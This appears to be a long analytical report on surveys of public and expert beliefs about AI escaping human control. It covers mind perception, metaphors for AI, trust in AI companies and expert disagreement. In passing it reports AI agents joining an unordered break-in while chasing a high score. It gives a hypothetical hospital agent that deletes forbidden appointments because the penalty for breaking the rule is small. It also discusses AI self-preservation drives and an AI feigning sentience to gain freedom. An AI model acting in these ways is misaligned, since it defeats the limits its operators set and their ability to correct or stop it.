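The 58% of people who rate AI's ethical decisions as worse than people's and the 45% who are afraid of extinction could be almost entirely separate groups. As few as 3% (58 plus 45, minus 100) might hold both views. The overlap with concern about oversight must be larger. Because 80% worry that humans will oversee fewer decisions, at least 38% must both have that worry and rate AI's ethical decisions as worse than people's.

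The two views also concern different abilities. An AI system doesn't need to be a good therapist or comedian to escape its developers' control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July used computing skills, and software is one of the areas where the public rates AI most highly. It is reasonable to fear a system that is good with software and bad at ethics.

Still, some people presumably doubt AI in general and fear it anyway. They may be afraid of future systems and not of the ones they have used. In the 2023 tracking survey by Anthis and colleagues, 75% agreed that AI may be harmful to future generations, 70% to people in the United States, and 59% to themselves personally. The 5-point gap between the first two figures shows the effect of time better than the 16-point gap between the first and third, because people often think that misfortune is more likely to strike others than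 themselves.

The finding that people expect AI to improve only slightly in ten years weakens this explanation. Only 13%, for example, expected it to be better than people at complex ethical decisions by then. But YouGov asked about AI "eventually" becoming more intelligent than people, which could mean in a century. A person can consistently expect little change by 2036 and still fear what AI will become decades later. The explanation therefore accounts better for fear of AI in the distant future than for a belief that AI could escape soon.

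A simpler explanation for worries about oversight is that people fear AI because it is incompetent. If a hospital's scheduling agent makes bad decisions, letting it make more is dangerous even if it never resists correction. In the spring survey, 64% had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. For decisions about deadly force, 53% trusted military leaders more than military AI systems, while 3% trusted the AI systems more. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* lists the problematic behaviour of current systems as one of four factors behind public and expert concern, but this is the paper's interpretation, not something respondents said.

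If people fear AI because they think it is incompetent, those who rate its abilities more highly should worry less. Heavy users fit this pattern. In July, they were more likely than people who rarely or never use AI to say that it beats humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creativity. They were also less pessimistic in the Annenberg survey. This is only weak support, because people who like AI for other reasons may both use it more and rate it more highly.

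People want oversight even of AI that works, so doubts about its competence can't fully explain their views. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that most people would still want a human involved in reading medical scans if AI had proved more accurate. Such doubts also don't explain why someone would expect an incompetent AI to wipe out humanity, unless they imagine people putting it in charge of weapons or power grids.

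It is also possible that many people never compare the two answers. They rate AI's translations in one part of a questionnaire and its threat to humanity in another, and nothing prompts them to make the answers consistent. There is a hint of this in the 2023 survey that asked for dates, where 57% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems and 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. These shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so a few people probably agreed with both statements. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, though, since people could keep control of AI and use it to destroy one another.

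YouGov's published tables break the answers down by age, income and party, but they don't show how the people who rated AI poorly answered the question about extinction. That comparison would show how many people hold both views, but not why. To learn why, an interviewer would have to ask respondents how their two answers fit together. Some might give the reason that came up in Slingshot Strategies' interviews, that AI's builders don't seem to feel in control. People could fear AI for that reason however well they think it works.

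## What do people think would make an AI act against its makers?

Pollsters seldom ask people why an AI system would act against the company that built it. Someone who expects this could have any of several causes in mind, and each calls for a different remedy.

Suppose the AI agent that runs the hospital's operating-theatre schedule locks the managers out. A nurse thinks the agent has come to want to stay in charge. A surgeon thinks it took the managers literally when they told it to prevent last-minute changes. An IT technician suspects an ordinary software fault, and a security guard suspects a hacker. A patient blames the company that sold the system without testing it properly.

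The nurse and the surgeon both describe an AI system doing something unauthorised that no person directed it to do. The guard describes misuse. The patient's explanation can be true alongside any of the others, since a more careful company might have caught the fault, the loophole or the hacker. The surgeon's and the patient's explanations both partly apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were trying to get a high score and OpenAI had failed to isolate them.

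Pollsters have often asked about misuse and trust in AI companies, and academics have surveyed people on whether AI has goals and feelings. There is much less evidence on whether people expect AI to malfunction or follow instructions too literally.

### Reasons in people's own words

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports on polling of more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025. Two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can use it maliciously, and that it is under too little control and regulation. These reasons are close to the explanations of the technician, the guard and the patient, and none of them is that an AI wants something.

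But people asked whether AI is "safe" may think first of a chatbot's medical advice. The polling also took place a year before the Hugging Face break-in, and people asked the same question now might think of rogue agents more often.

University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) comes closest to measuring the surgeon's explanation. It found that 69.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% that it will have valuable ones, so at least 21% agreed with both. "Unintended" could describe the harm done by a system that follows its instructions, but also a software fault or job losses that nobody planned. The survey also found that 59.4% agreed that using AI in this way will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", but the wording doesn't specify whether the AI or the scientists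 would cross them.

### People misusing AI, or AI acting alone

In Quinnipiac University Poll's September 2026 survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people misusing AI, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Among those who picked one of the two, the split was 61% to 39%.

Misuse was also the more common worry when CBS News polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, though most respondents worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The article's text gives no percentages, so the size of the gap is unclear. Quinnipiac's 33% includes only people who fear autonomous agents more than misuse, and the CBS poll suggests that a majority fear them to some degree.

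Neither comparison shows what people think would cause an autonomous AI to do harm. The nurse, the surgeon and the technician could all choose "autonomous AI agents", even though only the nurse thinks the agent wants anything.

"Humans" is just as broad a category. CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reports that a large portion of Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm people. Others may be thinking of fraudsters or the AI companies. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that, in a May poll of 2,064 adults, large majorities said AI companies encourage AI use to gain more power and to replace workers. Smaller majorities also saw medical and scientific advances, or simplifying everyday tasks, as motives. Someone who expects developers to use AI against the public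 would pick "humans" in Quinnipiac's question, and might well say elsewhere that AI is out of control.

### What people attribute to AI

The nurse's explanation depends on mind perception, which is how much people attribute thought, feeling or intention to something. The longest American series on mind perception is the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It polled 1,232 adults in late 2021 and 1,169 in spring 2023 with the same questions, and another 1,099 in mid-2023 with different ones. The researchers recruited new people each time from commercial survey panels and matched them to the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, income and education.

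Respondents rated how much AI has various mental abilities, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The table shows the average ratings that Anthis and colleagues report. A dash means the survey did not include the item.

| Ability | AI in general, 2021 | AI in general, 2023 | Large language models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
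| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 31.9 |
| Being friendly with humans | – | – | 51.4 |
| Maintaining human-safe goals | – | – | 45.7 |
| Controlling themselves | – | – | 45.0 |
| Seeking power | – | – | 44.1 |
| Having their own motivations | – | – | 42.8 |
| Deciding their own goals | – | – | 41.6 |
| Having self-awareness | – | – | 41.1 |

On average, people rated large language models, the systems behind chatbots, slightly below the midpoint for seeking power and having motivations of their own, and well below it for having feelings. But their ratings varied widely. The standard error for power-seeking was 0.94, which with 1,099 respondents implies a standard deviation of roughly 31 points (0.94 × √1,099). Many people must have rated power-seeking near the bottom of the scale, and many others well above the middle.

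Ratings near the midpoint can also come from people who are unsure. Respondents gave language models almost the same score for having human-safe goals as for seeking power, which could happen if undecided people left both sliders near the middle.

The survey's definitions may also have affected the ratings. It introduced AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans" and gave virtual copies of human brains as one example. People who pictured a copied brain had good reason to think it would have emotions. The survey defined language models in much drier terms, as algorithms that recognise, summarise and generate text, which may partly explain why they scored lower than AI in general.

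All four general ratings rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, but the rise may not have lasted. Averaging the four ratings gives 45.5 for 2021 and 48.6 for 2023. For the next wave, in late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues report a mind perception index of 45.6. If they calculated it in the same way, the average had returned to about its 2021 level, although the 2024 figure is unweighted and the researchers advise caution about trends.

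Perceived threat also rose between 2021 and 2023. Agreement that AI may be harmful rose from 69% to 75% for future generations, from 65% to 70% for people in the United States, and from 51% to 59% for "me personally." These statements don't specify a cause of harm, so a person worried about losing a job to AI could agree with all three.

When people rated whether "the average AI has intentions" on a scale from 0 to 10, the average was 4.0 in 2023, with no significant change since 2021. The growing sense of threat over that period therefore seems to have come from something other than a growing belief that AI has intentions.

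### Danger without consciousness

A system does not have to be conscious to act against its instructions. Suppose the hospital's agent scores each possible action by how many days it estimates the action would cut from the average wait, then takes the one with the highest score. Phoning patients to fill empty slots would save four days. Deleting follow-up appointments would save nine, but the managers have forbidden it, and the agent subtracts two days for breaking the rule. Deleting still scores seven, so the agent deletes the appointments. If the penalty were six days, deleting would score three and the agent would phone the patients instead.

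This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the agent feels anything. Real agents seldom work from such a tidy list, but training can have the same result. OpenAI's training made rule-breaking like the timestamp change more likely, whether or not the agent experienced being rewarded.

Being conscious doesn't make something disobedient either. A guide dog presumably feels a good deal and still does as it is told.

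Many people connect consciousness with danger. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, based on a May 2024 survey, asked about AI systems that have their own point of view and can perceive things or feel pleasure and pain. Of 825 American adults, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

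Each respondent saw seven of the 14 statements, chosen at random, so about 410 members of the public would have judged this one, which gives a margin of error of almost 5 points. People's tendency to agree with survey statements might also have inflated agreement by a few points. But respondents were divided on whether such systems would behave more morally towards humanity, so they were not simply agreeing with whatever they read.

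People who think consciousness would make an AI more dangerous may believe that a conscious system would have desires of its own and resent being given orders, as the nurse might. They may also believe it would be more capable. Most of the public in the same survey believed that an AI would need subjective experience to work at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. No majority of the AI researchers thought so for any of the tasks. People who think such work requires subjective experience could consider a conscious AI more dangerous because it is more capable, without thinking that it would want to rebel.

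Belief that AI is already conscious can't explain most of the fear. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 5%, rising to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. In the spring 2023 AIMS survey, 19% said that some existing AIs were sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as happiness and suffering. Another 42% said none were, and 39% weren't sure. Yet 75% of those with an opinion agreed that AI may harm future generations. Even if 10% of respondents had no opinion on that statement, at least 48% of the sample must have agreed with it without saying that any existing AI was sentient. Some of them may have expected AI to become sentient before it caused harm.

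The ratings of language models are a more direct test because they concern existing systems. People rated these models 44 for seeking power and 32 for having feelings, a gap far too large to be due to chance. At least some respondents evidently believe that a system can seek power without feeling anything.

Mind perception and perceived threat also vary separately from person to person. In 2024, the Prolific sample attributed less mind to AI than the nationally representative sample and felt less threatened by it. But a breakdown of these differences by Pauketat and colleagues implies that people who read and watch more about AI attribute more mind to it and feel less threatened. These are rough associations, and it would take an experiment to find out whether persuading people that an AI is conscious makes them expect it to disobey.

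Mistaken beliefs about AI consciousness could weaken human control. Caviola (2025) argues in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* that people who wrongly think an AI is sentient might oppose safety measures as "brainwashing" or give the system rights and autonomy too early. An AI system could also persuade people that it was sentient in order to gain more freedom.

In the 2023 AIMS surveys, 30% of respondents agreed that reprogramming AIs without their consent is wrong, and 45% agreed when the statement specified sentient AIs. In the 2024 survey, 49% of the public said that AI systems with subjective experience should have computing rights such as maintenance and access to energy. A right to energy could make it harder to justify switching off a system that misbehaves.

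### Metaphors for AI

Slider ratings depend on which abilities researchers list. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) instead let respondents describe AI in their own words. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited 12,933 Americans on Prolific and asked them for "the best metaphor for how AI works", in the form "AI is like … because …". They used software to group the 11,790 valid answers by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god, a genie and a thief.

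Someone who calls AI a thief may mean that it takes artists' work or other people's jobs, which are harms it could cause while obeying its owner. The genie comparison is closer to the surgeon's explanation, because genies in folk tales often grant wishes too literally, but it could also be praise for a machine that provides whatever its user asks for. The question was about how AI works, so it probably drew fewer answers about rebellious robots than a question about what AI might do would have.

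Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like each metaphor made AI sound. A language model estimated how likely the words "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI", compared with "it", and the score was

A = log(P(he or she) / P(it)).

In "AI is a teacher", "he" is more probable than "it", so the score is above zero. If the model gave "he or she" a probability of 0.6 and "it" 0.2, the score would be log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. "AI is a library" would score below zero.

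Over the study period, this measure of human-likeness rose by 34%, and a measure of warmth (how friendly and trustworthy AI sounded) rose by 41%. The metaphors and these scores together explained about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. More human-like and warmer metaphors were associated with more trust, and "thief" with less.

People who describe AI as a person mostly seem to imagine a helpful one. This counts against the idea that human-likeness makes people afraid of AI, though the pattern doesn't hold for every group. Cheng and colleagues found that women and older people were more likely to use human-like metaphors. Older people trusted AI more than younger people, but women have tended to trust it less than men.

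A metaphor is also weak evidence of what someone believes. People say that a car "refuses" to start even though they don't think it has intentions. The human-likeness score reflects the grammar of a comparison, and it rose while the AIMS ratings of AI's mental abilities seem to have fallen or stayed level.

### Do people doubt the machine or the company?

The patient in the hospital thought the company had been careless, but she had no theory about what the agent wanted. For someone like her, "AI will escape human control" may partly mean "these companies will not control it".

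The best evidence for this comes from the mid-2023 AIMS survey. The Sentience Institute, the research organisation that runs it, reports that 27% of American adults trusted the creators of an AI to maintain control of its current and future versions, and 23% trusted AI companies to put safety over profits. Yet 57% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. So at least 30% thought humanity could control AI but did not trust its creators to do so. If the 57% leaves out people with no opinion, that minimum falls to around a quarter.

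This group seems to doubt the companies more than the technology. They may expect governments to step in, or other engineers to do better. But the trust question is strict, because someone who trusted a company with its current model but not with a future one could not say yes.

More recent polls have found widespread distrust, but their questions weren't specifically about control. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little trust (29%) or none at all (45%) in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% both distrusted the leaders and had this concern.

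| Question | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust an AI's creators to maintain control of current and future versions, Sentience Institute | 2023 | 27% |
| Trust AI companies to put safety over profits, Sentience Institute | 2023 | 23% |
| Have a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | 24% |

A person can distrust executives over jobs, privacy or their politics and still believe that their engineers can switch a model off, so the similar percentages don't show that trust has stayed the same since 2023. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a Gallup and Bentley University finding that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly. This finding has the same problem, because most of those businesses use AI rather than build it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times comes closer to the patient's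 complaint. It found that 73% of adults in September worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

Distrust of the companies could make people expect a loss of control, or it could result from their fear of AI. For example, someone who believed the industry's warnings in September might reasonably have concluded that AI was dangerous and that the people issuing the warnings should not be building it.

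A pollster could separate doubts about the machine from doubts about its makers with a split-ballot experiment. Half the respondents would judge whether an AI built by a private company could escape human control, and the other half would judge the same AI built by an organisation they had earlier said they trusted. If, say, 60% of the first group and 45% of the second said yes, the 15-point difference would come from distrust of the company.

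It also matters whom people would blame. Anthis and colleagues cite Kneer and colleagues, who found that people's willingness to blame a harmful robot depended on whether it seemed to understand other minds. They also cite scholars who argue that blaming machines distracts from holding the people involved accountable. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a strong majority of the public thought that an AI with subjective experience should be held accountable for its actions. If the nurse persuades the hospital that the agent wanted power, the company that skipped the tests may avoid responsibility more easily.

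Many of those who distrust the companies don't expect the government to do better. In the May CBS News poll, two-thirds thought US government policy certainly or probably would not make sure AI is used in appropriate ways. But 91% of Quinnipiac's respondents in September said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who said it was very important.

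## How far do lay judgements differ from those of experts?

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) compared how 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public rated the same statements about AI. One statement was that in ten years AI "can no longer be controlled by humans". The public's average rating was +18.1%, on the "will happen" side of the scale, and the experts' was -24.2%, on the "will not happen" side.

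These percentages are average answers on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", with no neutral option. The researchers converted each answer to a value between -100% and +100% before averaging. If three people chose "will happen" and one chose "will not happen", the average would be (3 × 100 − 100)/4, or +50%. So +18.1% doesn't mean that the public sees an 18% chance of losing control, or that 18% of people expect it. It could come from a population that mildly agrees, or from many firm believers and slightly fewer firm doubters.

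Respondents also rated how risky each development would be for them personally. For loss of control, the averages were +43.9% among experts and +57.2% among the public, a gap of 13 points, compared with 42 points for likelihood. When asked to assume that it came true, experts judged it slightly more negative than the public did (-50.8% compared with -45.8%). Experts evidently also think losing control would be harmful, and differ from the public mainly in doubting that it will happen.

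| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Personal risk, experts | Personal risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | -24.2 | +18.1 | +43.9 | +57.2 |
| destroys humanity | -76.0 | -19.8 | +30.7 | +42.3 |
| considers humans as a threat | -46.7 | -11.6 | +23.3 | +39.3 |
| is more intelligent than humans | -5.9 | +17.6 | +15.7 | +49.0 |
| can recreate itself | +12.0 | +21.2 | +60.0 | +51.8 |
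| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +56.9 | +33.6 | +50.0 | +52.8 |
| is misused by criminals | +90.5 | +67.7 | +77.8 | +68.4 |
| Average of all 71 statements | +25.2 | +12.7 | +19.3 | +34.7 |

On most of the 71 statements, the experts thought the development more likely than the public did. But the public thought loss of control more likely than the experts did, and only the statements about AI destroying humanity and making people lonely had a larger gap in that direction. The experts were more confident than the public that criminals would misuse AI and that AI would make independent decisions affecting people's lives. They seem to expect AI to have a lot of autonomy without people losing control of it.

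The public also treated loss of control and extinction as different events, with averages on opposite sides of the scale.

The risk ratings are harder to interpret. Both groups rated AI destroying humanity as a lower personal risk than AI supervising their private lives, which makes sense only if some respondents lowered their rating because they thought extinction unlikely. If they did the same for loss of control, the risk and likelihood scales partly measure the same thing, and the experts' lower risk rating may simply reflect their lower estimate of its likelihood.

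### Who answered, and when

A survey panel recruited a sample of the German public that resembled the country's adults in age, gender, region and socio-economic status. The researchers recruited the experts less systematically, by emailing about 450 AI researchers, including their own contacts, and asking them to forward the invitation. Of the 119 experts they kept, 77 were from Germany. Half had five years' experience or less, and 62 described themselves as well-informed or as having basic knowledge, not as experts or recognised authorities.

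The groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. About 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public, and the experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. The experts answered the questions in English, while the public answered them in German.

To avoid tiring people, the researchers gave each respondent a random 15 of the 71 statements. This means that only about 25 experts and 232 members of the public would have judged the one on control. The paper gives no margin of error for individual statements, but it reports a standard deviation of about 67 points for likelihood ratings in general. If answers to this statement varied as much, the margin for the gap between the groups is

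1.96 × √(67²/25 + 67²/232) ≈ 28 points.

The 42-point gap in likelihood is too large to be due to chance alone, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 15 to 70. The 13-point gap in risk is well within its margin of error of about 26 points, so it could be due to chance. There is some support for the groups differing more on likelihood than on risk, because the same pattern appears for AI destroying humanity and AI seeing humans as a threat. It doesn't hold for AI becoming more intelligent than humans, where the gap in risk was larger than the gap in likelihood.

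Brauner and colleagues don't say when they did the fieldwork, but they published a first version of the paper in December 2024, so the answers are at least that old. Both groups may have changed their minds since then.

### Comparisons from the United States

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, is the largest recent American comparison of lay and expert views. The researchers surveyed a probability sample of 5,410 adults in August 2024, and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. They chose the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who lived in the United States.

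Pew Research Center's surveys of the public and experts didn't ask about loss of control. Their closest question was about harm. *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* reports that 35% of the public and 20% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years. The difference was larger among those who thought it unlikely, at 18% of the public and 46% of experts. Many people in both groups gave other responses, such as "somewhat likely".

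The public was also more likely to believe that AI would come to think on its own. Four in ten adults thought this likely, while nearly half of the experts thought it unlikely. The American results thus show a difference in the same direction as the German ones, with a much larger sample and a different question.

Experts and the public agree on many other dangers, so lay people are not simply more afraid of everything to do with AI. In Pew's survey, 66% of the public and 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, as were 55% of each group about biased decisions. Majorities of both groups also worried more about too little government regulation of AI than about too much.

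Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public. Female experts were closer to men in the general public than to male experts. Experts were more optimistic than the public among both men and women, but a mostly male sample of experts will make the gap look larger.

In a newer study, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the extreme promises and threats in public debate reflected their opinions. Karanam, a member of the team, writes that they asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and that the answers were very different from headlines about existential threats.

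These answers, like a ranking, show that loss of control isn't among the first things most researchers think of, but they don't measure how likely researchers think it is.

### Expecting slower progress but less control

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 panel gives little support to the idea that the public fears losing control of AI because it overestimates how fast AI is improving. The panel included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

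| Question, April–May 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date for a model to succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median forecast of the longest tasks a model will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Average rating of AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
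| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The public expected the slowest progress on software tasks and the smallest impact by 2040, and it was the least optimistic about AI's effect on the country. In Pew's survey, only 17% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive, compared with 74% of experts, but the public was more likely than experts to expect major harm.

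In the study by Brauner and colleagues, by contrast, lay Germans were less confident than experts that AI would make medical diagnoses or improve people's health, but more confident that it would learn faster and become more intelligent than humans. Perhaps lay people more readily accept sweeping claims about AI's superiority, while experts think first about particular tasks. If so, a forecast about software tasks is weak evidence of what people believe a superior AI would do.

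Members of the public can consistently expect slower progress and less control over AI than experts do, just as people can doubt AI's competence and still fear it. An expert may expect much more capable systems but also better methods for controlling them. The researchers didn't ask either group for its reasons.

The panel also gives a rough check on calibration, which is how well people's stated probabilities match what happens. It is too early to tell which median date, 2028, 2030 or 2037, was the most accurate. But in May the Mythos result passed the public's forecast for the end of 2026, and it was also close to what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters expected for the same date. All three groups probably underestimated the short-term pace, and the public's median was only slightly lower than the experts'.

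The superforecasters' two answers fit together best. They expected models, which could manage 1.5-hour tasks in April, to manage 3.5-hour tasks by December. This implies a doubling about every seven months, and at that pace models would manage eight-hour tasks in the second half of 2027, close to the superforecasters' median date of 2028. The experts' short-term forecast implies almost the same pace, but their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, so their two answers fit together poorly, though better than the public's.

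These results show which group follows AI benchmarks more closely, but they are much weaker evidence of which group is better at judging loss of control, because people who are good at predicting how capable AI will be can still be poor at predicting how it will be used. Brauner and colleagues cite research by Recchia and colleagues, who found that experts' predictions are usually only slightly more accurate than other people's.

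The panel also shows that experts' views have been changing. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating of AI's impact rose by 0.20 points for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and 0.07 for the public. If experts have also become more worried about control, the German study may overstate the current gap. But a higher rating doesn't necessarily reflect more worry, because someone can raise it when they expect more benefits.

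### How much experts disagree

An average of expert estimates also doesn't show how widely experts disagree. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, puts it at effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

Field surveyed 111 people working or studying in AI to find out what causes such differences. Most of the 1,090 people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. He asked them how well they knew eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI.

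Field found two clusters of beliefs among experts. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think people could always turn it off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and tended to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

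Experts who knew more about AI safety were less likely to agree that people could always turn AI off. Scalable oversight, for example, covers methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people. Among experts who knew this concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Almost two-thirds of the experts knew at most the name of another safety concept, instrumental convergence, which is the idea that an intelligent system will tend to seek things like self-preservation whatever its main goal is.

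Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. His correlations offer only modest support for this. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of -0.30 with believing that people can turn AI off, the strongest he reports between a safety concept and a belief. Squaring that gives 0.09, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in the belief. Familiarity with the safety concepts had almost no correlation with agreement that researchers should be concerned.

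It is also unclear whether reading about AI safety makes researchers worry or worried researchers read more about it. The roughly ten AI safety researchers in Field's sample may account for part of the correlation, because they knew the concepts well and overwhelmingly rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off. Participants' views changed little when Field had them read a short article and rate the statements again. A simple lack of information is therefore a less convincing explanation, although one article is a poor substitute for knowledge of AI safety.

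Field also asked the experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and published a selection of their answers, several of which contradict one another. One expert named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, while another complained that people "rule out [catastrophic risk] as impossible". A third named the idea that people can turn off badly behaved AIs.

Some other experts blamed films for the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate people. Others thought the fear of rogue AI distracted from unethical companies and from slow harms such as growing inequality. One thought people wrongly assumed that all warnings of catastrophe were about today's language models. Field presents only a selection of answers and doesn't report how many experts gave each kind, so we can't tell which misconceptions experts most often see in others.

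### Is lay fear a lack of knowledge?

In the University College London survey by O'Donovan's team, AI researchers tended to hold a "deficit" view of the public. On this view, people fear a technology because they don't understand it, so teaching them about it should reassure them.

Some evidence supports the deficit view. Brauner and colleagues cite studies that found more trust in AI among people with more technological competence, and suggest that experts' familiarity with AI may reduce their sense of risk. The deficit view would also predict the gap between experts and the public.

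But Brauner and colleagues also cite Lee and colleagues, who found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were also more likely to be very concerned than those who said they knew hardly anything.

Experts' views also varied with the kind of knowledge they had. In Field's survey, experts who were more familiar with Markov random fields, a statistical tool, were more likely to think that AI that outperforms humans is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). Experts who knew more about AI safety were less likely to think that people can always turn AI off. Courses in machine learning and AI safety might therefore have opposite effects on an anxious member of the public.

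Some of the gap may reflect values and personal circumstances. McClain and colleagues found that 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, while 43% of the public expected it to harm them. Someone who gains little from AI has good reason to be more concerned about a given chance of disaster than someone whose career depends on AI. But this can't directly justify a different estimate of likelihood, which is where the German groups differed most on loss of control.

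The deficit view also assumes that experts are a reliable standard, but that depends on who counts as an expert. Brauner and colleagues accepted researchers with only basic knowledge of AI, Pew included people who presented on ethics or business, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has economists and policy researchers. In Field's sample, agreement that people can always turn AI off averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the average was 2.9 among academics and 1.3 among safety researchers. With equal numbers from those two groups, it would have been 2.1. Most safety researchers share an ordinary person's doubt that AI can always be turned off, though many AI researchers do not.

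Experts also have interests. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private companies. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the University College London survey, people working in the industry were more likely than the British public to favour letting companies train AI on any publicly available data (25% compared with 20%), while academic researchers sided with the public. People who build AI may play down its dangers because they profit from it, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought it was safe. Safety researchers also have a professional interest, since their field receives more attention and money when people take the danger seriously.

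These expert surveys are all too old to include reactions to the incidents of July 2026, which weakened some of the experts' reassurances. One of Field's respondents described current language models as "non-agential", yet about 700 agents built on such models joined an attack that nobody had ordered. That expert could still be right that the models have no motivations of their own, but this did not keep the agents from joining the attack.

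The 35% of experts who thought people could always turn AI off could point out that people did stop the agents. But someone first had to notice what the agents were doing, and OpenAI was slow to do so. The German public's expectation hasn't come true either, but the ten years that Brauner and colleagues asked about run until around 2034.

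## Do warnings, vocabulary and fiction change what people believe?

Some AI experts in Field's survey blamed films for the idea that AI will turn on people. The specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly complained that popular culture keeps the public from understanding what AI can do now. Other critics blame writers who describe software as if it thinks, or researchers who warn of extinction.

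Researchers can test these explanations by randomly assigning people to read or watch different things, then comparing their answers. The experiments on vocabulary and warnings are more direct than those on fiction.

### Describing AI as if it were a person

Anthropomorphic language attributes human capacities, such as wanting or deciding, to an AI system. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language affects what readers believe about several subjects, including loss of control.

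Between January and May 2026, the researchers collected 900 responses on Prolific from English speakers in the United States, and kept only people with no background in computer science. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, then answered more questions. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right in a quiz on the articles. The final sample was 815.

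Each participant read one of five packets of articles, assigned at random. Two packets were about large language models and two were about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. For each technology, one packet used anthropomorphic language and the other used plain language. The fifth packet consisted of warnings about AI.

The researchers made the two versions by editing the same source articles. They changed verbs that people associate with human activity and whether the AI or its users seemed to be acting. For example, "AI is crafting content" would become "AI is being used to produce content". One packet stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

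Hou and colleagues measured beliefs about loss of control by asking people how strongly they agreed with three statements before reading and three different ones afterwards. They compared how much the average answer changed among readers of the anthropomorphic version with how much it changed among readers of the plain version.

The analysis used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses, here that the wording has no effect and that it has some effect. A factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the data are seven times as probable if the wording has no effect as if it has some.

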